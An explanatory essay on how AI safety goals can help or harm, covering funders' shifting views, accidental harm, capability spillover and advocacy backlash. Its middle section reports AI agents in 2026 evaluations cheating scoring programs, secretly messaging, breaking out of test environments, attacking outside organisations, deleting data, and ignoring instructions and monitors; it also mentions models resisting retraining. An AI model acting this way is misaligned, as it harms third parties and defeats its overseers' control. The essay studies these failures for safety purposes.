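# AI safety goals that could help or harm: how to judge them and which to start on

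## What is an intermediate goal, and why is it hard to know whether one helps?

Since the mid-2010s, a small but growing field of researchers, charities and officials has worked on the danger that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. AI systems might help someone design a biological weapon, or might act in ways that nobody can control. The gravest danger is existential risk, which means that humanity could die out or permanently lose most of its prospects. This risk is too large to work on directly, so people pursue narrower aims that they hope will lower it, such as licensing the developers of frontier models (AI models among the most generally capable of their time), testing those models for dangerous capabilities, and slowing development. They disagree about which of these aims would lower the risk, and some of the aims might raise it.

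Such an aim is usually called an intermediate goal. Rethink Priorities, a think tank that does research for funders and other organisations, defined the term in a survey on AI governance (the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how AI affects society). An intermediate goal is more specific and more "directly actionable" than a high-level goal, such as reducing existential risk from AI accidents, but less so than a particular intervention. The survey covered 53 intermediate goals.

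A recent grant illustrates these levels. The high-level goal is to reduce existential risk from AI. One intermediate goal under it is to give governments and the public a clearer view of what frontier models can do. Epoch AI, an organisation that publishes data and benchmarks on AI progress, is one of the projects under that intermediate goal. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch's work.

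Most of the difficulty is in judging the intermediate goal, because whether a project helps or harms depends on the goal it serves. If a clearer view of AI progress makes governments act more sensibly, then a well-run Epoch does good. But if better data mainly persuaded more governments to join a race, a well-run Epoch would do more harm than a badly run one, and even careful checks of its staff and budget wouldn't reveal the problem.

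### Whether a goal is achievable, and whether it is good

Rethink Priorities offered a comparison from global health, where "develop better/cheaper malaria vaccines" would count as an intermediate goal. The hard part there is making the vaccine, since hardly anyone doubts that the world would be better off with one. In AI governance, a funder has to ask both whether anyone can achieve the goal and whether achieving it would be good. Answering one question doesn't help answer the other, since a bill with enough votes to pass could still be a mistake.

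Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the AI governance programme at the American funder Open Philanthropy, used the term "sign uncertainty" in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020). It means not knowing whether achieving a goal would be good or bad, as distinct from not knowing whether the goal can be achieved. The sign is the plus or minus in front of the effect. He said he encountered this uncertainty more often in AI governance than in some of the funder's other areas, such as grants for technical research on making AI systems do what their designers intend.

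Downside risk is the chance that an effort leaves the world worse off than it would have been without that effort. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A mixed-sign goal is an intermediate goal with a substantial chance of helping and a substantial chance of harming.

A goal can carry downside risk even when its sign is hardly in doubt. A botched vaccine trial, for example, could injure volunteers and discredit vaccination. A mixed-sign goal may still have a clearly positive expected value, just as a gambler can know a bet is favourable without knowing whether it will pay. Funders have to treat the risk of doing harm differently from the risk of achieving nothing. Open Philanthropy practised "hits-based giving", which accepts many grants that achieve nothing in exchange for a few that achieve a great deal. Muehlhauser pointed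 out, using a hypothetical $1 million grant, that this approach can absorb far more harmless failures than harmful ones, because a harmful grant not only wastes its own budget but also offsets some of the gains from other grants.

### How one funder's view moved

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is a good case to follow because it has funded AI safety since 2015 and its staff have written about their doubts during that time. Most of the money has come from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

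Muehlhauser opened his 2020 account with a success from another field. After the Soviet Union broke up, the Nunn-Lugar Act paid for former Soviet states to secure and dismantle their nuclear arsenals, and by 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Two American foundations had funded the task force whose report helped persuade the senators. He used the example only to show that work on governing a technology can have very large effects, but it also makes a useful contrast with AI safety goals. A foundation in 1991 could reasonably wonder whether Congress would act, but it had much less reason to wonder whether fewer loose warheads would be an improvement.

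Muehlhauser could name few goals as clear for AI. He was concerned with "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. He gave two examples of goals that he did not know would help or harm.

One example was tighter regulation in the United States and Europe. It might reduce catastrophic risk, but it might also shift the advantage to states that typically have lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation, so that the most powerful systems would come from the places least likely to handle them well. The other was faster AI progress in general. Faster economic growth might make politics less of a fight over fixed shares, which could help countries cooperate. But faster AI progress would also leave less time to develop and test the safeguards that transformative AI would need. In each example, the good and bad effects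 could easily both be real. Whether the goal helps overall then depends on which effect is larger, and listing the considerations on each side is not enough to determine that.

Because of this doubt, Open Philanthropy put much of its AI governance money into research on which intermediate goals would help, into training and careers, and into advice for governments and companies. It backed a few goals directly, including better methods for gaining high assurance in advanced AI systems, but Muehlhauser said it had no concrete list of goals because its expectations were still changing. He thought even the past work he praised had probably improved the odds of a good outcome only slightly, and typically some doubt remained about whether it had helped or harmed.

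In 2021 he was, if anything, more pessimistic. After hundreds of hours of discussion with other veterans of the field, he reported very little consensus on which intermediate goals were net positive. They did not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would reduce existential risk, and he suspected there was less agreement than a few years before. Open Philanthropy then commissioned the Rethink Priorities survey as one attempt to address this disagreement.

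By April 2023, Muehlhauser was willing to name policies that he guessed would reduce existential risk in expectation. The list in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) includes licensing and mandatory testing of frontier models. He cautioned that every option had "complicated mixtures of pros and cons", that many experts opposed each one, that none had received enough scrutiny, and that any of them could prove net-negative in many ways, "upon further analysis or upon implementation". He was writing for himself, not his employer, and disclosed that he sat on the board of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, without shares or pay. Several of the measures would have applied to Anthropic and its competitors. He has since left the board to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to board of directors*.

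His position had changed less than a list of twelve policies suggests. In 2020 he found it hard to identify goals that would clearly improve the odds. In 2023 he offered goals that he tentatively thought would do so, which is a lower standard, and someone can meet it without having learned much about whether a goal helps or harms. He gave as reasons for speaking up that AI had advanced, that people kept asking him for ideas, and that half of the experts who answered one survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. These are reasons to think that the danger is serious and that the time for policy has come, but they don't support his particular policies. He left out most of his reasoning on the individual measures and said that the post should not convince anyone, so it is good evidence of what a well-placed grantmaker believed but much weaker evidence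 that the policies would work.

In a footnote to the list, Muehlhauser wrote that a year earlier he had weakly favoured policies that boost the American AI industry, such as subsidies for chip factories and public money for AI research. He now weakly expected them to do net harm, partly because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner, and he said more analysis could change his mind back. His reversal is an example of sign uncertainty, since even a specialist was unsure whether a major class of policies would do more good than harm.

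Critics had other reasons to question whether the ideas would do more good than harm. The economist Tyler Cowen, whose response a reader posted beneath a copy of Muehlhauser's list, accepted some of them if regulators applied them liberally. He thought requiring security features on advanced chips amounted to surveillance of computing and would drive a lot of activity underground. He also complained that the fears behind the list had never been modelled, and asked why government subsidies for AI had escaped criticism. Judging by the footnote, the two men were closer on subsidies than Cowen's tone implied.

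In 2025 the funder's leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, quoted the two puzzles of 2020 in full in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* and described what had changed. AI had advanced quickly, and its geopolitical importance had grown. The heads of leading AI companies now said publicly that the risk of catastrophe deserved priority. Researchers had also begun to observe some of the behaviour that people had previously only predicted, including models acting strategically to avoid retraining.

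Berger and Oehlsen were firmer about regulation than Muehlhauser had been in 2020. They wrote that governments have many policy tools they can and should use now against the worst risks. They spoke well of proposals to make large developers adopt certain safety practices, but were sceptical of rules that target smaller harms. They still saw substantial expert disagreement about how different policies would affect risks and benefits, and they proposed to test several theories and adapt. They also did not settle whether it is better to speed AI up or slow it down. They thought it very important that democracies keep their lead in AI over authoritarian countries, which is a reason not to slow down, whereas Muehlhauser had second thoughts about subsidies because he worried they might speed AI up.

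Most of the changes on their list concern how large and how near the danger is. They make the choice of goal matter more but do little to show whether a goal would help or harm. If transformative AI is closer than people thought, a good regulation would help more and a bad one would do more harm. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, told Semafor's editor that the early bets on AI safety had "aged really well" (Smith, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, 2026). There is some evidence for this. When OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a group that Berger's organisation had helped to start, to analyse the breach. This supports the bet that AI risk deserved attention and expertise, but it doesn't show whether tighter regulation or slower progress would reduce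 the risk.

The funder's 2026 statements suggest that it has learned to work around the uncertainty more than to resolve it. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger wrote that the organisation had no single theory of how to make AI go well, and that it was spreading its funding across work that seemed "robustly good across many different futures". Watney took over the US AI policy portfolio from Muehlhauser in July, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026).

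Watney wrote in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that it is surprisingly hard to know which technical limits would be worth enforcing today. For example, he recalled that two or three years earlier, specialists agreed that developers should include AI alignment research in the text a model first learns from, so that the model would understand what people want from it. The emerging view is now the opposite, because the same text can teach a model how to evade the safeguards it describes. A law requiring this practice would now look like a mistake. Watney therefore prefers measures that preserve option value, meaning the ability to change course later, and above all institutions that can learn and correct themselves. Marsh, who is outside the funder, likewise found in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that some proposals look great at first but fail once one traces their effects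 through a scenario.

Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion this year to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, up from $168 million in 2024. With this much more money involved, misjudging whether a goal helps or harms could have much larger consequences.

### Harm from execution and harm from success

Muehlhauser's caveat that a policy might prove net-negative "upon further analysis or upon implementation" points to two ways a goal can go wrong.

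Harm from execution is damage caused by the way people pursue a goal, and more care could reduce it. Political spending is a current example. In *The Flood*, Leicht warns that if the new wealth of AI company employees reaches American politics too visibly and through too few organisations, it will galvanise opponents and could make the whole subject toxic for candidates. He suggests spreading the money across more organisations, not giving up on AI safety policy.

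Harm from success is damage caused by achieving the goal, so careful execution does not prevent it. Both of the 2020 puzzles involve this kind of harm. If strict rules in America and Europe shift the lead in AI to less cautious states, a skilful campaign for those rules makes things worse sooner.

Whether a harm comes from achieving a goal or from executing it badly depends partly on how the goal is stated. Watney, for example, sees "essentially no downside" to having the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that assesses AI models, so long as it has enough money and is "well-functioning". He may well be right, but "well-functioning" makes competent execution part of the goal, which leaves only harm from success to consider. An advocate who campaigns simply for a bigger budget has to consider harm from poor execution as well.

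## How can a widely supported goal do harm when it is pursued carelessly?

Testing AI models before release has wide support. Yet in July 2026, several models being tested attacked companies and people who had no part in the tests. The goal was sound, but the testers had not isolated the models properly. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, covers this kind of harm. It leaves out problems that turn out to be bad to solve, so it is almost entirely about harm caused by how the work is done.

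This harm is easy to miss because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a first-year medical student takes charge of an injured pedestrian and gives passable first aid. The student seems to be helping, but if a passer-by was about to call an ambulance and now doesn't, the patient is worse off than if the student had stayed away.

### How careless work does damage

Many accidents happen because someone takes on a task beyond their skill and makes a mistake that an expert would have foreseen. 80,000 Hours' usual example is Scared Straight, an American programme that took young people into prisons to frighten them off crime but increased it instead. Harm can also follow when the person is right. In 1847 the physician Ignaz Semmelweis showed that infections fell when doctors cleaned their hands, but after misunderstandings and hospital quarrels his superiors demoted him and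 his colleagues gave up the practice. Thousands of patients died before other researchers proved him right.

A loosely specified aim does harm in a different way, because people can meet it without doing any good. When British hospitals faced a penalty for waits of more than four hours, some asked ambulances to drive more slowly to shorten the wait at the hospital. Many AI safety aims could be met in a similar way. For example, a funder who pays for "alignment research" may get work that mostly improves products.

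Work that improves products can do more harm than good if it also brings dangerous systems closer. 80,000 Hours does not list this way of doing harm. It matters much more in AI than in most charitable work, because the people who study how to make a model follow instructions use the same models, data and training methods as the people who want to sell it.

Well-meant warnings can spread dangerous information. Someone who learns that a new technology could serve as a weapon may want to alert the public so that politicians act, but the warning also reaches people who would like such a weapon. Newcomers are especially likely to make this mistake because they often can't tell which facts are sensitive. Testers of AI models face the problem constantly, since a test that finds a dangerous capability leaves them with a record of how to do something dangerous.

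Damage to a field's reputation hurts people who did nothing wrong. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he was making money to give it away. When FTX collapsed and prosecutors charged him with fraud in December 2022, the causes he had claimed to help suffered too. Most cases are much smaller. For example, a founder pitches a half-considered idea to every rich donor who might be interested and comes across as naive. Those donors then refuse to meet the next person with a similar plan.

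Early choices can also be hard to undo, as 80,000 Hours found. In its first years it promoted "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job, often in finance, and donating much of the salary. The charity was not confident that this was the best option, but the idea brought easy publicity. It has since said several times that most people should not earn to give, yet many still think it is the charity's top recommendation, because journalists draw on earlier articles and an organisation attracts people who already agree with what it first said. A badly drafted definition in the first AI safety law could last in the same way, because later legislators might copy it and companies might build their procedures around it.

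A project can also hinder a better one just by existing. After 80,000 Hours announced that it would research careers, others in its circle put off starting anything similar. This is most wasteful when the announced project never really begins.

### Why mistakes cost more on important and neglected problems

80,000 Hours advises people to work on important, neglected problems and to seek influence over them. It points out that each part of this advice makes mistakes more harmful. Setting back an important problem does more damage than setting back a trivial one. In a neglected field, one person can change the whole field's direction, for better or worse, whereas a bad paper in a large field has little effect among thousands of others. And the more influence someone has, the more it matters if they are wrong. For example, a novice who persuades a government to adopt a bad AI law wastes other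 people's time and may make them less safe.

The guide treats global health as a relatively safe field, because it is large and respected and people can often measure whether they are succeeding. It says AI policy and strategy "might be the very riskiest that we recommend". People dispute whether the field is legitimate, success is hard to measure, and much of the work is getting rival groups to cooperate. Poor measurement is probably the worst of these problems. If a vaccination programme is failing, people can see it in the number of cases, but a campaign for licensing AI developers could run for years without anyone knowing whether it had lowered the risk of catastrophe.

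Some of this description is out of date. AI safety is less neglected than it was when a handful of people could set its direction, and one funder now expects to commit more than $1 billion in a year. Any one bad project should therefore do less damage to the field. But the field's leading organisations now advise governments and test the most capable models, so their mistakes can do more harm than before.

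The charity's simplest recommendation is to drop any option that might do great harm if a safer one is available. It concedes that the options with the greatest potential benefits often carry the greatest risks, and that people have to reason more carefully in such cases. It also suggests working in an area for one to three years before leading anything high-stakes, which is a significant delay if transformative AI is close. The charity also worries that cautious readers will heed such warnings while reckless ones ignore them, leaving the risky projects to the people least suited to run them.

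### Testing for dangerous capabilities

AI developers and government institutes test whether a model could help with serious crimes, including breaking into computers. In a typical cyber evaluation, the tester gives the model a simulated network and asks it to find a hidden piece of data. To measure the model's full ability, the tester switches off the filters that would block such behaviour in a public product. Switching them off is reasonable only if the model can't do damage outside the simulation.

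Three organisations disclosed in the summer of 2026 that models they were testing had done so, or had tried to. The accounts are in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the *Incident Report* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. A month later, Anthropic described what it had paused and restarted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

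| Who ran the test | Whom the models reached | What the tester stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on its own systems | Hugging Face; a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal; OpenAI's own research systems | The test runs, and later some training | By 26 August some research work was slowly resuming under new controls |
| Anthropic, in environments built by the testing firm Irregular | Three organisations in the July disclosure, with a further incident disclosed in September | All cyber evaluations on 23 July, then higher-risk training environments for several weeks | By 31 August cyber evaluations and most of the training were running again |
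| AISI, on its own systems | A public software project on GitHub and several people online | All related evaluations, and staff access to the most capable models | AISI began adding tighter network controls and live monitoring |

The largest incident was OpenAI's, which involved AI agents, models that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI meant them to work separately and offline. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had discovered a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research.

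The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that nobody could solve as set, so they looked for ways to fool the scoring program, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages during the incident, 93% were among those 198. Checking in advance that each task had a solution would have removed much of the motive to cheat. The effort was also pointless, because OpenAI's scoring program did not perform the check that the agents were trying to get around.

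OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier but "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", in the words of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One of its teams noticed forbidden messaging and internet access in late May. At the start of July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the affected service and let the evaluations restart, but the people in charge of the response did not know about the messaging or what it meant. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for trouble, but had not applied it to these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because the company had by then improved its monitors with this incident in mind.

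Anthropic's failure was more ordinary. It told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. One model attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's, got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, and deleted records. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

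Anthropic began looking for such incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. In September Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed for even longer, from January to August. Its first search of 141,006 test runs had missed the incident, and it found it only while gathering records for METR.

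The September analysis also changed Anthropic's diagnosis. In July the company had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, mainly because the models had written that everything around them was simulated. After rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had interpreted signs of the real internet in whatever way let them carry on, and that they were too willing to do harm to finish a task. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed. The company still thinks that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. Both conclusions can be true, because better containment would have prevented the damage without making the models behave any better.

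AISI had deliberately left internet access on, because a human attacker would have it. It ran its challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, the model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended every run within an hour. The institute has found no resulting real-world harm. It admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

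Follow-up work has made clear instructions, the easiest precaution, look less reliable. In July Anthropic thought its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had said which systems were off limits. But on 23 October AISI and Anthropic published reviews of the GitHub case, and *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model kept going even when the researchers told it that its target was a real person unrelated to the test. When Anthropic replayed the case from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Clear instructions might be enough for some models, but a tester can't know in advance which ones.

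More care could have prevented nearly all the harm to outsiders, and most of the precautions are mundane. Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep the test environment offline by default, check that it is sealed before each evaluation, confirm that the task has a solution, give the model its limits as instructions, and run a live monitor that ends the test if the model exceeds them. Isolation probably matters most, because monitors can fail too. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, but one of its systems for reviewing records afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led that system to conclude that nothing was real.

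This kind of care has significant drawbacks, and it can be misdirected. From April, months before the disclosures, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new product features. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outside firms. OpenAI reports "significant cost and delays to frontier research" from its response. AISI's tests could become less accurate, because a model tested offline may look less dangerous than it would be in the hands of a criminal with an internet connection. The institute has therefore not banned internet access from its tests, but its staff will have to justify it each time.

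Most of what is known about these failures comes from the organisations responsible for them. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the period they examined, excluded its own investigation and planned fixes from their scope, and could remove non-public information from their report. They also say that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgement calls. The account of the warnings in May therefore relies on OpenAI's word. Anthropic has since offered outsiders more access. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR researchers now have access much like that of Anthropic's staff. The company can't veto what they publish, although it can require them to remove information in a few predefined categories.

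Disclosure also carries risks. Anthropic published the record of the Mythos 5 software incident so that others could study it, but in July it withheld the rest to protect the organisations that its models had attacked. A full account would be more useful to other testers, but it could also help attackers.

Testing still looks worthwhile, because the same models would have existed without the tests, and fewer people would have been reading records of what they did. The tests revealed the behaviour by accident and on the live internet, and Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning, so AISI gives the tests a little too much credit when it argues that uncovering behaviour like this is what it exists to do. The known damage so far is limited to stolen credentials and data, some deleted records and a great deal of cleaning up, but that may change. AISI writes that in several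 cases only human vigilance made the difference between failure and success, so testing a much more capable model with the same precautions might well do more harm than good.

### Safety research that also makes models more capable

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers who worried about AI risk did much of the early work, because they wanted to train models on goals that nobody could write down as a formula. The method later helped turn raw language models into ChatGPT, whose success drew a great deal of money and talent into AI.

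Paul Christiano, who led some of that early work at OpenAI, defended it in a January 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that having people judge a model's behaviour was the simplest plausible approach to alignment, and that researchers had to get it working before they could work on harder problems, such as supervising a model on tasks that people can't judge unaided. He thought the commercial effect had been small, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well at the time, and because the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody else would have developed it. He added that if safety researchers had held back, people would have underestimated what models could do, and progress would have come later and more suddenly.

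Christiano was judging his own work, and nobody can know how long companies would have taken to develop RLHF without him. His argument about timing is also weaker today than it was for 2017, when a small group of safety researchers was adding slightly to a slow field. A funder spending hundreds of millions of dollars can't assume that the by-products of its work are negligible. Christiano also wrote that research on RLHF is not automatically good, and that people should not treat progress on it as progress on alignment.

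Ren and colleagues found a way to measure that last worry in their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of ability and condensed them into one general capability score for each model, using a statistical method that finds the single scale along which the models differ most. They then compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on various safety tests. If the two rankings nearly match, a company can report progress on safety just by building a more capable model.

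Scores on several popular safety tests, including TruthfulQA, which many researchers had used to measure honesty, largely tracked general capability. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, did not track it. On tests of hazardous knowledge, more capable models looked less safe. A funder can use these results to avoid paying for improvements that would happen anyway. But a correlation across existing models can't show that any particular safety technique made a model more capable. A technique could improve truthfulness alone and still raise scores on a test that usually tracks capability.

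In his 2023 list, Muehlhauser wanted the American government to fund specific kinds of research on alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing. He warned that if the government did not specify the kinds well enough, its money could "widen (rather than shrink) the gap" between what the best models can do and the available methods for making them safe. If a programme advances safety methods by one year and capabilities by two, the gap grows by a year even if every safety project in the programme succeeds. Nobody can really measure either kind of progress in years, which is partly why a loosely specified programme could go wrong without anyone noticing. Muehlhauser did not think all research funding carried this risk, and he thought even the broadest funding for research on defending computer systems would help.

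Anthropic's work in 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate the two kinds of progress. AI companies train models on large collections of automatically scored practice tasks, and a model sometimes learns to get a high score without doing the task. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its collection for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults, including some that rewarded cheating and some that were broken. Later, it deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. Before this training, the model did not behave nearly as badly.

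So repairing practice tasks is safety work, and a loose definition of "safety research" would rightly include it. It is also good business, because a model that does the task is a better product than one that fakes the result, though Anthropic did not report how much more capable the repairs made its models. Developers would have strong reasons to pay for much of this work without charitable money, and a funder could reasonably leave it to them.

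Other research from the same company seems easier to tell apart from ordinary product development. In September Anthropic rebuilt part of the Mythos 5 incident as a test. Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the more recent Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. A model can be excellent at breaking into computers and still stop when the target is out of bounds, so a test like this has a better chance of measuring something other than ability. The results call for caution because the newer models misbehaved only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated. As with the ambulances, a good score also becomes weaker evidence of how models will behave elsewhere once developers train them to pass the test.

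Funders can therefore remove some of the by-product by defining the research narrowly, asking applicants how the work would help someone who cared only about capabilities, and declining projects that companies would pay for themselves. They need specialists to do this well, and narrow definitions will exclude some good ideas that nobody anticipated. Keeping results private is another option, but it also slows down other safety researchers. Some overlap will always remain, because making a model reliably do what people want also makes it more useful. The goal still looks worthwhile if funders choose the research with this in mind. A large programme for "AI safety research" in general is much less promising and could easily do harm.

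### Public advocacy and the backlash against it

Advocates try to persuade the public and politicians that AI is dangerous enough to need new rules. If they do it badly, they may create opponents who would otherwise have stayed out of the argument. 80,000 Hours warns that accidental harm is especially likely in fields in conflict with another group, because the other side can use one person's mistake to discredit everyone.

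Tyler Cowen's response to Muehlhauser's list shows how one proposal can reduce a reader's goodwill toward the others. Cowen partly agreed with the other proposals, but he strongly disliked the one for security features on advanced chips. He predicted it would hurt the "brand" of effective altruism, the movement he associated with the list, and hoped the country would rise up against such ideas. This is only one economist's reaction in 2023, but it is a good reason not to publish a long list of proposals when a short one will do.

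Organised opposition came later and was far better funded. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a new network of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. That November the network chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill requiring safety plans from the largest AI developers. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

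The growing economic importance of AI, rather than the advocates' own conduct, probably explains most of the money spent against them. Berger and Oehlsen give this explanation for the "new and well-financed opposition", though they have an obvious interest in it, since their organisation funds many of the advocates and the alternative would put some of the blame on its grantees. Companies with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake had strong reason to fight binding rules, however politely anyone proposed them. The cryptocurrency industry ran a similar campaign in the 2024 elections through a committee called Fairshake, even though no movement worried about human extinction had provoked it. Opponents targeted Bores for sponsoring a bill that had a real chance of becoming law, and a more careful tone would hardly have changed that.

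This reply is less able to explain why others join the opposition. An industry will defend its profits in any case, but voters and politicians with no stake in AI companies may be swayed by how the argument looks. If one party comes to see AI safety as the other party's cause, its members have a reason to vote against even modest measures. Berger and Oehlsen want the work to stay bipartisan for this reason, because American legislation depends so much on support from both parties. Large gifts from an AI company make that harder. Whatever the company's motives, they also make it easy for opponents to say that safety rules are a way for it to hold back its rivals. Leicht's advice to spread political money across more organisations would make the work look less like a single coordinated campaign, but it wouldn't reduce suspicion of the donors.

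No one has measured how much of the hostility comes from careless advocacy, and it would be difficult to do. Comparing states where campaigners were loud with states where they were quiet would be misleading, because campaigners and the companies that oppose a bill both go where it has a chance of passing. Until there is better evidence, it seems reasonable to assume that more careful advocacy could have prevented little of the industry's spending, but rather more of the distrust among people who might have been persuaded.

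The main drawbacks of that care are slower progress and less attention. Advocates would have to drop proposals that frighten potential allies, avoid predictions that could soon look foolish, and recruit supporters in both parties before they seek publicity. Some of the proposals they drop may be good. 80,000 Hours warns against too much caution, since worrying about reputation can keep people from making useful contributions at all.

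Advocacy for specific, limited requirements on the largest developers still looks worthwhile on this evidence, because much of the opposition would have appeared anyway. Mass publicity about the dangers of AI is harder to judge. It may win support that quiet work in legislatures never could, but it also gives millions of people their first impression of the subject, and a wrong impression will be very hard to correct.

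## When could achieving the goal itself make things worse?

A campaign to slow AI development could succeed and still raise the risk of catastrophe if the law it wins drives research to a country with weaker safeguards. More careful campaigning wouldn't prevent this, because the harm depends on facts the campaigners don't control, such as how quickly foreign developers could catch up. In most cases like this, whether the goal helps depends on one or two such facts.

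### How one estimate can change the answer

The simplest example is that Luke Muehlhauser went from weakly favouring American subsidies for chips and AI research to weakly opposing them. *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy (Luke Muehlhauser)* (Lizka, 2023) reproduces the footnote in which he explained the change.

Subsidies could reduce the risk by giving the United States a longer lead, if Americans would handle transformative AI more carefully than their rivals. But they could also increase it by adding to the world's supply of chips and ideas, which would bring transformative AI sooner and leave less time to prepare. Muehlhauser changed his mind partly because subsidies were likely to bring that date forward.

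Suppose, for illustration, that a longer American lead does 6 points of good and each month of lost preparation does 2 points of harm. Subsidies that bring transformative AI two months closer would then do 2 points of net good, but if they bring it four months closer, they would do 2 points of net harm. Experts' forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive differ by years, so nobody can rule out a two-month error in estimating how much sooner subsidies would bring it.

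Tyler Cowen joked that anyone this worried about AI progress should also shut down skilled immigration, perhaps starting with Canadians. Muehlhauser had already considered immigration and thought it might be an exception, because it moves existing talent to America, whereas a subsidy creates new chips or new research. But he wasn't sure, since a researcher might advance AI faster in America than at home. He was more doubtful about a national research cloud, a publicly funded computing service for researchers. He guessed that it would speed up AI research broadly and let more people train dangerously large models.

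His answer on subsidies could change again. A chip factory takes years to build, and if transformative AI arrives before the factory opens, the subsidy will have neither hastened it nor lengthened the American lead. Research money takes effect much sooner, so the closer the expected date of transformative AI gets, the less sense it makes to judge factory subsidies and research money together.

### Slowing or pausing frontier development

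In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. The argument for a delay is that safety research, legislation and security improvements all take months or years. If capabilities grow more slowly while this work continues, people will understand more about AI systems by the time the systems become dangerous.

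The timing of a slowdown may matter as much as its length. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd argues that one extra year could reduce the risks significantly if it comes when AI systems first become able to speed up AI research. A year would delay the benefits of AI only slightly, and he thinks it would be much easier to achieve politically than an indefinite pause. He fears that AI progress would otherwise accelerate enormously within 3 to 12 months, and would like to spread this acceleration over ten years. Muehlhauser likewise thought in 2023 that it was more important to create the ability to slow down later, in the most dangerous period, than to slow down immediately.

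Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made the opposite case in a September 2023 essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She argued that a pause would lower the quality of safety research, because researchers could test their ideas only on the weaker models that already existed. She also argued that it would push capabilities research underground or into countries with looser rules. She expected chips and training methods to keep improving during a pause. When it ended, developers could use several years of improvements at once, and society would have to adapt to one large change instead of a series of small ones.

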